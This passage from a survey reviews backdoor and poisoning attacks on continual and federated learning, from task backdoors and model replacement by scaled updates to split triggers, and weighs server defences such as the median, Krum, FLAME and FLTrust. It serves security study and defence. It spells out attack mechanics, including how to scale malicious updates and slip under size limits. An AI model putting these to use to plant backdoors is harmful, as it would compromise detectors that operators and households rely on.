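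Some parts of a network change less than others during later training. In an experiment with five image tasks, 200 neurons that were important for the first task changed by 0.05 on average over the next four tasks, while 200 neurons chosen at random changed by 0.36. Different tasks relied on largely separate neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks. A backdoor in the important neurons should therefore last longest.

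Their latent task backdoor puts this idea into practice. The attacker controls the training of a single task, finds its important neurons and embeds the trigger's effect in them, using the loss

L_latent = L(triggered data) + max(0, L(clean data) − ε)

The second term is zero while the clean loss is below ε, so training concentrates on the trigger once the model performs well enough on clean data. The attacker does not tamper with any later training.

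The blind task backdoor takes another route. The attacker slips altered code into the software that calculates the loss, without ever seeing the data. The code adds triggered examples and minimises

L_blind = L(clean data) + λ·L(triggered data)

while limiting how far the losses on earlier tasks may rise. The altered code runs at every update, so this backdoor persists partly because the poisoning never stops. The latent attack is the better test of persistence.

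Guo and colleagues tested each attack on all 36 combinations of six continual-learning methods, two network designs and three image datasets. They planted the backdoor in the first task by adding a small square, the trigger, to 5% of its training images. The latent attack's success rate, averaged over the tasks, ranged from 82% to 95%, and the blind attack's from 85% to 99%. The latent attack's success rate was roughly 90% both against replay methods and against methods that restrict changes to weights or outputs.

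In a direct comparison using one of the six methods, the blind and latent attacks averaged 92% and 90%. The three older attacks averaged 73% to 75% and declined markedly over the five tasks. In a further test that supports the researchers' explanation, a backdoor placed in random neurons instead of important ones began to fail at the second task.

The latent attack also worked with other triggers. With an orange ball placed in front of the camera, it succeeded 82% to 86% of the time. In a text classifier, adding a baseball player's name to messages about hockey caused them to be classified as messages about baseball. That backdoor had an average success rate of 93.4% over ten tasks and still worked 85% of the time in the last one. Starting the attack at a later task made little difference.

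The latent attack lowered accuracy on clean inputs by about 4 to 5 percentage points in three of the four groups of results. An operator with a backdoor-free model for comparison could notice this drop, though Guo and colleagues call it negligible. The researchers also adapted the attack to evade each of two existing defences, which then barely reduced its success rate.

Both attacks required more than poisoned data, so hijacking a camera would not be enough. The attacker would have to control the gateway or supply the pre-trained model or the training code. The experiments used no sensor or traffic data, and their later tasks mostly added new classes. A model that monitors a pump, by contrast, may keep the same classes for years while the readings slowly shift.

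A retest raises further doubt about how widely the result applies. Lin and colleagues' version of the latent attack succeeded only 9% to 25% of the time against the same five methods, using the same photographs as above. For A-GEM, which both studies tested, Guo and colleagues report success rates of 89% and 93%, while Lin and colleagues report 20%. Lin and colleagues used a large pre-trained network and kept its main part frozen, which probably left the attacker few suitable neurons. They also ran each test only once.

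*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for the general idea. It studies networks that classify points in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Eight ordinary backdoors faded over 35 tasks. The researchers then designed a trigger whose effect on the weights resembles that of clean data, so that methods for preserving clean knowledge would preserve the backdoor too. They report that the backdoor persists, but their attacker also controls how the model trains on the first task.

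### An attack on a traffic detector

In *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as computer-controlled machinery), Salish and Kuniyilh (2026) target a cloud model that separates normal traffic from attacks. The model uses synaptic intelligence, a weight-protection method that scores each weight by how much its changes reduced the loss during training.

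The attacker controls a few devices and runs a trigger generator, a small neural network that alters their normal traffic. The generator learns changes that move the model's weights along nearly the same path as unaltered traffic would. The model should then learn the trigger as a feature of normal traffic and retain it as it would any other. The attacker later adds the trigger to malicious traffic.

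With 20% of the normal training data altered, the model's F1 score on triggered attack traffic was about 0.7. Salish and Kuniyilh regard this as a success, but they give no attack success rate. If the score measures attack detection and there were no false alarms, an F1 of 0.7 means the model still caught about 54% of the triggered attacks.

The results on clean data are also odd. The model without a backdoor scored 0.94. With 20% of the data altered, the backdoored model scored 0.91 according to the text but 0.93 according to the table. The table gives a score of only 0.87 with 5% altered, so the smallest attack lowered the score the most. The paper reports no repeated runs to show whether this is due to chance.

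The set-up also differs from the situation in the title. The traffic came from 420 machines and 30 servers, not from IoT devices. The attacker can see the training loss for each example, but a camera that only uploads data to the cloud would not receive it. If all devices send equal amounts of normal traffic, an attacker would need to control at least a fifth of them to alter 20% of it, which is more than "a few" in a large system.

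The experiment doesn't measure whether the backdoor persists either. Its two "tasks" are normal traffic and attack traffic, and the paper does not track the backdoor through a series of later updates or test any defences.

### Protecting the update process

A replay buffer deserves closer checks than the incoming data because the model trains on its contents repeatedly. *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) notes that models are especially likely to overfit stored examples, so a wrong label there is unusually harmful. The buffer is also small, so an operator can run tests on 500 windows that would take too long on every window a gateway receives.

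Zhong and colleagues used activation clustering to check the training data after each task. In one test, the method flagged 3,021 images, including 2,896 of the 3,000 poisoned ones. The researchers could then correct the labels and repair the model. But the trigger was a bold chequered square, and the method looks for a group of about the size predicted by the poisoning rate, a rate that a real defender wouldn't know. The ten poisoned windows in the example buffer might also be too few to form a recognisable group, so it makes more sense to check the full month's data before choosing what to store.

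Lin and colleagues filter the data before training on it. Their method splits each class into two groups and treats the more compact one as suspect, because examples that share a trigger tend to resemble each other. It then relabels and recovers the suspect examples that seem safe. Across three attacks and three image datasets, the attack success rate was at most 1.2% and clean accuracy was above 90%. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the filter and spreads the poisoned examples out.

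This filter could also flag legitimate device data when there is no attack. A kettle's normal traffic is very uniform, and cameras that have just received new firmware may form a compact group. Discarding that group would remove the data the model was being updated to learn.

Other proposals limit what the buffer can preserve. Alfous and Kuniyilh suggest replaying trusted examples more often, giving old ones less weight and deliberately allowing some forgetting, but they test none of this. In the worked example, deleting windows after three updates would stop poisoned ones from being replayed again. It would also delete the only recording of a rare fault, and keeping such recordings is often the reason for having a buffer.

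Delayed acceptance can use a longer delay for the replay buffer than for training. A gateway might train on new data after a week but wait three months before storing any of it for replay. If the operator discovers a hijacked camera in that time, its data has affected a few updates but will not be replayed in later ones. Holding data back from training as well is safer, but the model then lags behind the drift. In the digit experiment by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, accuracy fell by 53 points over 15 rounds without updates, an average of 3.5 points per round, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a delay could lose. None of these studies tested delayed acceptance, and it fails against an intruder who stays hidden for longer than the delay.

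Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, let the operator restore a version from before the attack instead of searching the current one for a backdoor. Each checkpoint must include everything the next update will use: the buffer, the importance scores and any earlier model that serves as a reference. In the worked example, restoring the model but keeping the current buffer would start the poisoning again. Deleting only the poisoned windows would leave the backdoor in the current model, perhaps for a long time if a penalty protects the weights that encode it.

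Operators can also run an old checkpoint beside the current model. If a recent update introduced a backdoor, the two models' outputs should differ on triggered traffic, although they will also differ wherever drift has made the old model wrong. All of this depends on knowing when the compromise began. A device that left the factory with a backdoor may have no clean checkpoint, in which case the operator would have to train a new model on data from other devices.

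## Malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker can hijack a participant, such as a smart-home gateway, instead of a device behind it. In this attack, called model poisoning, the attacker chooses both the data and the training procedure, can edit the trained model directly, and can change tactics every round.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) compared model poisoning, where the attacker controls participants outright, with poisoning only their data. On an image-recognition task with 100 participants, controlling 1% of them worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. On a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, controlling eight was enough for a backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning alone required 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but the results section gives 2.5%, or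 about 2,000. On either figure, model poisoning needed at least 50 times fewer participants.

### Replacing the shared model

The attack follows from the averaging formula. Suppose N participants with equal amounts of data all take part in a round. If G is the current shared model and L₁ to Lₙ are the N local models, the new shared model is

new G = G + (1/N)·[(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (Lₙ − G)]

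This is federated averaging written in terms of changes to the model. Suppose the last participant is malicious and wants the new shared model to be X, a version with a backdoor. Setting the new G equal to X and solving for Lₙ gives

Lₙ = G + N·(X − G) − (sum of the honest participants' changes)

The attacker doesn't know the honest changes. But once the shared model is nearly finished, those changes are small and largely cancel out, so the attacker can leave them out:

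Lₙ ≈ G + N·(X − G)

The attacker therefore multiplies the desired change by the number of participants, and the server's averaging divides it by the same number.

For example, suppose there are 100 participants and one parameter in the shared model is 0.40. The attacker wants it to be 0.50. If the attacker submits 0.50 and the other 99 submit 0.40, the average is 0.401, and the backdoor is almost gone. If the attacker submits 0.40 + 100 × 0.10 = 10.40, the average is (99 × 0.40 + 10.40)/100 = 0.50. Even if every honest participant raises the parameter by 0.002, the result is 0.502, which is close to the target. The attacker does the same for every parameter in the model.

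If the server selects and averages only ten models in a round, scaling the malicious update by a factor of 10 is enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed a factor of 100 because their server divided by all 100 participants even though only ten took part.

Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, points out that a malicious participant could also report a larger dataset than it has when the server weights models by their amounts of data. If 99 honest gateways have 1,000 examples each and the attacker claims 99,000, the attacker's model gets half the total weight.

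In the image experiment, a single malicious participant in a single round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually. The same attempt with poisoned data alone failed. The triggers were features such as green paint or racing stripes on a car, so unaltered images could activate the backdoor. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a defence, still treats model replacement as the primary threat and combines it with a backdoor attack in its tests.

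### Staying close to honest updates

A value of 10.40 among values close to 0.40 is easy to spot, and a server can reject or shrink such an update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the attacker's training:

L = α·L_class + (1 − α)·L_anomaly

L_class measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples, L_anomaly measures how unusual the model would look to the server, and α sets the balance between them. A simpler method is to train the backdoored model normally and then scale it only as far as the server allows. If the server in the example above limits each change to 1, the attacker can submit 1.40, which moves the average to 0.41. Reaching 0.50 takes about ten such rounds if honest training doesn't undo the progress. Ten attackers who each submit 1.40 could reach it in one round.

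Poisoned updates are harder to catch when participants hold different kinds of data, because honest updates can then look unusual too, and the server can't reject them all. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects privacy, but it stops the server from inspecting any single update.

Neves's attack makes many small changes to the model instead of large ones. It makes them late in training, when honest updates have become too small to overwrite them quickly. The attack reached backdoor accuracies above 90% and evaded ten defences, but the attacker has to keep taking part for many rounds.

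The trigger can also be less conspicuous. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to photographs of faces, and trained the malicious participants' models to misclassify those people's hair colour. The training penalised these models for differing from the shared model. With 10–20% of participants malicious, the attack had high success rates under five ways of combining updates. Tests that use only a bright square in the corner of an image may therefore overstate how well a defence works.

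### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

Several attackers can also divide the trigger between them. In the distributed backdoor attack that Xie and colleagues published in 2020, each attacker trains on one piece, and they later use the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than a single attacker with the full trigger. But they compared four attackers with one, so the advantage could have come from the extra attackers.

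Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of such attacks and found that none had compared a split trigger with a full one used by the same attackers. They made that comparison as part of 875 training runs on image classifiers. In the main tests, 100 participants each held part of the data, the server picked ten of them at random each round, and the trigger was four short bars in a corner of the image.

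Increasing the number of attackers from one to four, all with the full trigger, raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model. With 14 attackers, the gain reached 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned.

They also repeated Xie and colleagues' original comparison. A hundred rounds after the attack, four attackers who each used one piece of the trigger had a success rate 8.5 points higher than a single attacker who attacked once, which matches the advantage first reported. But four attackers who each used the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker, and one attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the benefit therefore came from sending more poisoned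 updates.

Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. On one set of photographs, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger was 16.6 points ahead of the full trigger when the bars were in the four corners, but 9.6 points behind when they were close together. Models trained on the split trigger also learned the pieces as separate triggers. The best single piece typically had 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. A defender who tests only the full pattern would not discover that single pieces also work. Lian and colleagues tested only images, so it's unclear what "far apart" would mean for sensor readings or network traffic.

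A split-trigger attack also depends on the server selecting the malicious participants. Xie and colleagues included every attacker in every round of their main image tests, which a real attacker can't arrange. When *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested the attack with random selection, it failed on one image dataset even without a defence on the server. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, mainly uses random selection because it is more practical.

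### Backdoors that outlast the attackers

A backdoor in a shared model usually fades once the attackers stop, as it does in continual learning. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) studied which honest participants' data causes this fading. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Honest participants' photographs of ordinary cars look similar but are labelled "car", so training on them teaches the model to classify the striped-wall cars correctly again. Photographs of birds help preserve the backdoor.

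Dai and Li removed some classes from the honest participants' data to test how this affected how long a backdoor lasted. The backdoor lasted much longer without images of ordinary cars and faded faster without images of birds. Removing other classes made little difference.

In the Chameleon attack, the malicious participant uses contrastive learning to move the embeddings of triggered images towards those of birds and away from those of ordinary cars. It then trains the final layer with the rest of the network frozen. The table shows how many rounds after the attack the backdoor's accuracy fell below 50% for good.

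| Trigger | Chameleon | Best of three older attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front of a striped wall | 1,106 | 283 |
| Car with racing stripes | 264 | 70 |
| Bicycle on a black background | 661 | 229 |

How long 1,106 rounds take depends on the service. At one round an hour they take 46 days, but at one a week they take 21 years. The attack also took a lot of work beforehand, with one malicious participant in every round for 150 or 230 rounds.

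The server in these tests already limited the size of updates. When Dai and Li added any one of three further defences, the bicycle backdoor lasted only 72 to 150 rounds. More uneven data also reduced Chameleon's advantage. In one test, its bicycle backdoor lasted 261 rounds, compared with 230 for an older attack. Households and factories tend to have very uneven data, so Chameleon's larger gains may not carry over to connected devices.

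On the other hand, a traffic classifier might preserve a backdoor unusually well. If the attacker's target answer is "normal", every honest gateway has plenty of normal traffic, which corresponds to the birds in the earlier example. Few gateways have recordings of real attacks, which would correspond to the ordinary cars. Honest participants might therefore do little to erase the backdoor, though no one has tested this.

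*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also found that backdoors lasted longer as the malicious share of participants rose from 10% to 15% and 25%.

### Vehicles that learn without a server

Federated learning can also work without a server, with participants sending their models directly to each other. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with 100 vehicles, 94 of which have data. Each vehicle receives safety messages with the position and speed of nearby vehicles, and learns to recognise messages that are part of a flooding attack. After each round of training, it averages its model with those of its neighbours.

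The researchers planted a backdoor by setting the position in some attack messages to a fixed point, which served as the trigger, and relabelling those messages as harmless. They first tried this on one vehicle that learned alone. With 8% of its training data poisoned, the vehicle accepted 89% of attack messages with the trigger, and with 10% it accepted 94%. An unpoisoned model accepted only 1.5% of them.

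The attack was much harder when the vehicles learned together. The attacker had to poison the data of 70 vehicles to reach an average success rate of 90% across the network. With ten vehicles, the rate barely exceeded 20%.

Demir and colleagues conclude that shared learning makes the network more resilient, which is true against an attacker who must break into vehicles one by one. But shared learning would offer little protection against someone who can reach most of the vehicles at once, for example through a faulty update. If all 94 vehicles have equal amounts of data, poisoning 10% of the data in 70 of them alters 7.4% of the total, similar to the share that worked on the lone vehicle.

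The simulated attacker changed only data. A vehicle that sent out a scaled-up model could do more harm, because a neighbour that averages five models gives each one far more weight than a server that averages 100 does. Each vehicle would also have to detect the attack by itself.

Demir and colleagues report that removing messages with unusual positions improved detection of triggered attacks by an average of 38.8%. This defence had an easy task because it focused on position, the feature that contained the trigger. A second defence, against flipped labels without a trigger, caught 78% of the poisoned examples but also flagged 27% of the clean ones.

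### How many participants can an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that most research assumes far too many attackers. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The researchers, some of whom work at Google, consider 0.1% of devices a realistic upper limit for poisoning data and 0.01% for poisoning models, which requires deeper access to the device.

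Their reasoning is mostly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a botnet or build one, then hide it from security software and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing ad fraud, which fits what investigators have found real botnets doing.

They then measured general degradation at these shares, with plain averaging and no defence. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

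| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That seems fair for data poisoning but generous for model poisoning, since a ten-point loss of accuracy is large when only one participant in 10,000 is malicious. Their case is stronger for servers with a simple defence, such as a limit on the size of updates, because accuracy then usually falls by less than one point even when 1% of participants are malicious.

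The researchers did not test backdoors, so these results don't settle the matter for them. They consider general degradation harder to achieve than a backdoor because it has to affect all kinds of input. In the word-prediction experiment, eight of the 80,000 participants were malicious. This is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic, although the server had no defence. Neves reports that 0.1% can be enough for a backdoor if the attack continues for enough rounds.

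Even if only a small share of participants are malicious, random selection is likely to include one over many rounds. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that each round's participants are drawn at random from the whole population, so the number of attackers varies between rounds. If 0.01% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 50 participants per round, the chance that a round includes an attacker is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that at least one round includes an attacker is about 99%. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect later training by honest participants to repair the damage. Cao and Gong reply in *MPAF* (2022) that security concerns the worst case, and that an attacker selected near the end of training leaves no time for repair.

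Cao and Gong object mainly that an attacker doesn't have to hijack real devices, because one computer can imitate many phones at a much lower cost. In one of their tests, adding fake participants equal to 10% of the real ones lowered accuracy by 32%, even though the server discarded extreme values. This attack also reduced accuracy in general rather than planting a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded fake participants, arguing that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning.

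An IoT service can block most fake gateways by checking each gateway's cryptographic key. But an attacker can buy genuine gateways, and IoT services are often much smaller than Gboard. At $25 per device, controlling 0.01% of a billion participants costs $2.5 million, while controlling 1% of 10,000 participants costs $2,500.

### When most participants share a backdoor

Many defences assume that most participants are honest. *FedSurrogate* (2026) assumes an honest majority among all participants, while *FAROS* (2026) assumes one among those selected in each round. Some methods need a slightly larger majority. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a rule called Krum tolerates at most 8 attackers among 20 participants, whereas a bare honest majority would allow 9.

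Even if most participants are honest, the server may select a mostly malicious group in some rounds. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten participants at random, at least six will be malicious in about 4.7% of rounds. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) found that backdoor success rose abruptly in such rounds. However, 30% is far more than an attacker could normally control.

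A backdoor installed at the factory could change that. The argument that follows is an inference, and none of these studies tested it.

Nguyen and colleagues' DÏoT has one model per device type, and they define a type as a family of devices from one manufacturer with similar hardware and software. Devices with the same factory backdoor would therefore probably share a model. Suppose a service protects a million homes, 5,000 of them have a certain camera, and 4,500 of those cameras have a factory backdoor. The attacker controls a camera in only 0.45% of all homes, but in 90% of the homes that train the camera's model.

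The cost argument doesn't apply when a manufacturer installs the backdoor, because it does so once and customers pay for the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an insider at an app company who could reach 10% or more of participants, but they exclude this case because such an insider could probably control the server too. But one company may make a connected camera while another runs the detection service, so the manufacturer could control most of the participants' data without controlling the server.

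An attacker who controls a camera behind an honest gateway can only poison data, as in the 2020 attack on DÏoT, but one who controls the gateway also controls the training. The worst case would be a detection service that runs only on one manufacturer's routers.

An attacker who controls a majority of participants does not need to scale up the malicious updates. In the earlier example, if 90 of the 100 participants are malicious and submit 0.50 while the rest submit 0.40, the average is 0.49. Each malicious update is small enough to pass a size limit, and a rule that discards outliers would discard the honest updates.

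The attacker would still need a reason to poison the model instead of selling access to the devices. A service could also reduce one manufacturer's influence by training a single model on many products, but it would lose the low false-alarm rate that DÏoT gets from its separate models.

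## Defences at the server that combines model updates

In plain federated averaging, one malicious gateway can move the shared model as far as it likes by sending a large enough update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights has this weakness. Lowering a participant's weight doesn't help, because an attacker can send a larger update to make up for it. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits what any one update can do. (Papers on the subject call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything at all.)

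### One set of updates under four rules

The following example uses invented numbers for five gateways and a model with two parameters. Each gateway sends its proposed change to each parameter. Gateways A, B, C and D are honest, and E is malicious. A, B and C are in ordinary homes, but D's household works nights, so its devices are busy when the others are quiet.

| Gateway | Change to parameter 1 | Change to parameter 2 |
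|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D (honest but unusual) | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| E (malicious) | 3.0 | −4.0 |

To compute the coordinate-wise median, as defined in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), the server sorts each parameter's five values separately and keeps the middle one. For parameter 1, the sorted values are −0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, so the median is 0.2. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, in this example one at each end, and averages the rest.

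With clipping, the server shrinks any update longer than a set limit, keeping its direction, and then averages the updates as usual. An update's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, which is 5 for E. With a limit of 0.5, the server divides E's changes by ten, to 0.3 and −0.4. The other four updates are within the limit and stay as they are.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, keeps a single update and discards the rest. The server gives each update u a score:

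score of uᵢ = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

Here n is the number of updates, f is the number of malicious updates the server allows for, and ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ is the distance between two updates. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates. A is at a squared distance of 0.01 from both B and C, so it scores 0.02. B and C score 0.03, D scores 0.63 and E scores about 49. The server applies the update with the lowest score, which is A's.

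| Rule | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average without E | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average with E | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Clipping, then average | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Krum | 0.20 | 0.10 |

All four rules limit the attack's effect, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also lose most of what D learned, since their results are close to the average of A, B and C alone. A detector trained this way would keep treating night-time activity as suspicious, causing false alarms in D's household.

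### What each rule assumes

Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants, and the server has to guess f. It also needs the honest updates to lie close together. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition behind the original proof:

c · (average squared distance of honest updates from their mean) < (length of their mean)²

The constant c depends on n and f. With 20 participants, it is about 42 if one is malicious and 808 if eight are. To meet the condition, the typical honest update can differ from the mean by no more than about 15% of the mean's length in the first case and 3.5% in the second. Updates from households with different devices and habits will rarely be that similar. The condition also gets harder to meet as training goes on, because the mean update shrinks towards zero while the differences between households remain. Bagdasaryan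 and colleagues' attacker waits for this later stage, when the model is nearly finished.

If the condition is not met, the guarantee no longer applies, but the defence may still work. The honest updates in the example do not meet it, and Krum still rejected E. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), which deals with uneven data, proves a bound for a slightly altered Krum that holds however much households differ. The squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean, where κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With eight malicious participants out of 20, κ is 18. The bound becomes weaker as the differences between households grow.

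An attacker can also exploit Krum's bias towards updates with close neighbours. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack in which all the malicious participants send the same small update, which points against the honest average. The distance between these updates is zero, which lowers their scores. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a test with ten participants, only one of them malicious, in which Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, while the shared model still performed well on its ordinary task.

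Taking the median works only if the honest values for each parameter are centred in the right place. *Fall of Empires* gives a small example of how this can fail. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction even though the server has picked an honest value. This can happen only because the honest values lie on both sides of zero, which is more likely when participants have uneven data.

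The problem is worse in large models. An attacker who can shift the median of each parameter by 0.01 can move a model with a million parameters by a total distance of 10, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows at the same rate, unless the honest updates meet stricter statistical conditions.

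The amount of data per participant matters too. The first analysis of these two rules, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), puts the error of the trimmed mean at roughly

α/√n + 1/√(n·m)

where α is the malicious share, n is now the number of examples per participant and m is the number of participants. More participants reduce only the second term. With 10% malicious, the first term is 0.01 when each participant has 100 examples and 0.001 when each has 10,000. A service that learns from kettles, which produce little traffic, can't make up for this by signing up more homes.

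Clipping relies on harmful updates being large, so it fails against an attacker who spreads the change over many rounds. A tighter limit would slow E down but would also shrink D's update, the longest of the honest ones. Servers often add random noise after clipping to weaken any remaining backdoor. This relies on the noise damaging the backdoor more than the model's ordinary performance, which it didn't do in the 2020 attack on DÏoT.

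*FLAME* (2021) combines clustering, clipping and noise. The server first groups updates by direction and discards those that point away from the main group. It then clips the remaining updates, shortening any that are longer than the median, and adds noise. The noise comes last because the amount needed to remove a backdoor depends on how much malicious influence is left. FLAME estimates this amount without access to training data. The clustering is meant to catch only the malicious updates with the most impact, while clipping and noise are meant to handle the others.

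An update's direction is a poor guide to whether it is malicious when data differ between households. In the example, the update from D, the household that works nights, points 97 degrees away from the average of A, B and C, while the update from E, the attacker, points 83 degrees away. A server that checked only direction would therefore find D more suspicious than E.

*FLTrust* (2020) does not require most participants to be honest. The server collects a small clean dataset, computes its own update from it, and gives each participant a trust score by comparing their update with its own. In tests on six datasets, the shared models were as good as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when a large share of participants were malicious and adapted their attacks to the defence.

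This defence relies on the server's data being clean and representative. Data recorded in ordinary homes would probably give D a low score. *BackFed* also objects that holding such data contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning, though an IoT operator could record devices in its own laboratory without collecting data from anyone's home. The bigger risk with laboratory recordings is a factory backdoor. If the operator buys a camera to record clean traffic and the camera is already compromised, the resulting dataset will lead the server to trust the malicious updates.

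### A common test of attacks and defences

In most papers, researchers test a new defence against attacks and in settings they chose themselves. *BackFed* implements 14 attacks and 17 defences and runs many of them under the same conditions. In the main test, a set of small colour photographs is divided unevenly among 100 participants, ten of whom train in each round. The attacker controls ten of the 100 and poisons 20 of every 64 examples they train on. The attack begins once the shared model is fully trained and lasts 300 rounds. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the last 30 rounds.

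| Rule | Fixed trigger | Optimised trigger (A3FL) | Scaled update, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 98.9 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 75.8 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 99.6 | not reported |

In the last column, the attackers scale up their updates to replace the shared model, and clipping and the trimmed mean stop them almost completely. In the first two columns, the attackers train over many rounds and keep their updates small, so these rules have little to cut off. Krum works better against these small updates but fails in the last column. The researchers attribute this failure to the scaled updates being close to one another, the weakness described above.

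Some defences did worse than no defence. FLAME is the clearest case, with 84.2% against 58.2% for no defence. Part of the gap may come from how far the server moves towards the new model each round. Smaller steps slow an attack, and the defences may not all have used the same step size.

FLAME's filter also removed mostly honest updates. In rounds with an attacker, only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious, and it caught 11.5% of the malicious ones. In rounds without an attacker, it removed 39.3% of the updates. BackdoorIndicator, a defence that plants a test task in the model to reveal backdoors, falsely flagged 99.1%.

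A second dataset, of handwritten characters, is closer to the situation in real homes because each of its 3,550 participants holds one person's handwriting. Krum still limited the fixed-trigger attack to a 0.2% success rate. But an "edge-case" attack, which uses rare natural inputs as the trigger, succeeded 96.5% of the time against Krum, compared with 91.6% against plain averaging.

The researchers also tested Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one, and gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round. With a fixed trigger, it identified 83% of the malicious updates on the photographs but only 26% on the handwriting. With the edge-case attack, it identified 84% on the photographs and 2% on the handwriting. The two tests differ in other ways, including the model and the number of participants per round, so uneven data may not explain the whole drop. A real server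 would not know how many updates were malicious and would probably do worse.

The most effective attack, IBA, uses a neural network to generate its triggers and had a 100% success rate against almost every defence on the photographs. Its triggers already worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, so part of its success is evasion, which no way of combining updates can be expected to prevent. One rule, robust learning rate, reverses the change to a parameter when too few participants agree on its direction. It reduced IBA's success rate to 60.8%, but a model trained with this rule and no attacker was only 27.9% accurate, compared with 74.8% with plain averaging.

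The other rules lowered accuracy less. Without an attack, accuracy was 73.3% with clipping, 72.6% with FLAME, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median. Combining one round's updates took between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds under every rule, compared with 0.35 seconds under plain averaging, so computing time was hardly an obstacle. Krum scales worst because it compares every pair of updates, and the number of pairs grows from 45 for ten updates to 499,500 for 1,000.

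*BackFed* also found errors in the published code of earlier attacks. Most attacks added the trigger after the image had been prepared for the model, when a real attacker could not change the image. The original A3FL code allowed pixel values that no image can have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Older papers may therefore overstate some attacks as well as some defences. The defence tests all use images, so the rankings may not carry over to network traffic.

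### Attackers who know the defence

In *BackFed*, the attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses. *Hammer and Anvil* assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending anything. No real attacker would see all the honest updates, but a defence that holds against this one should also hold against weaker attackers.

The argument is that the effective defence depends on how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones. Filters detect large deviations, and clipping shrinks them. Small deviations plant only a weak backdoor, which a little training on clean data afterwards can remove. If the server uses only filters and clipping, or only this later training, an attacker can choose a deviation that its defence doesn't handle.

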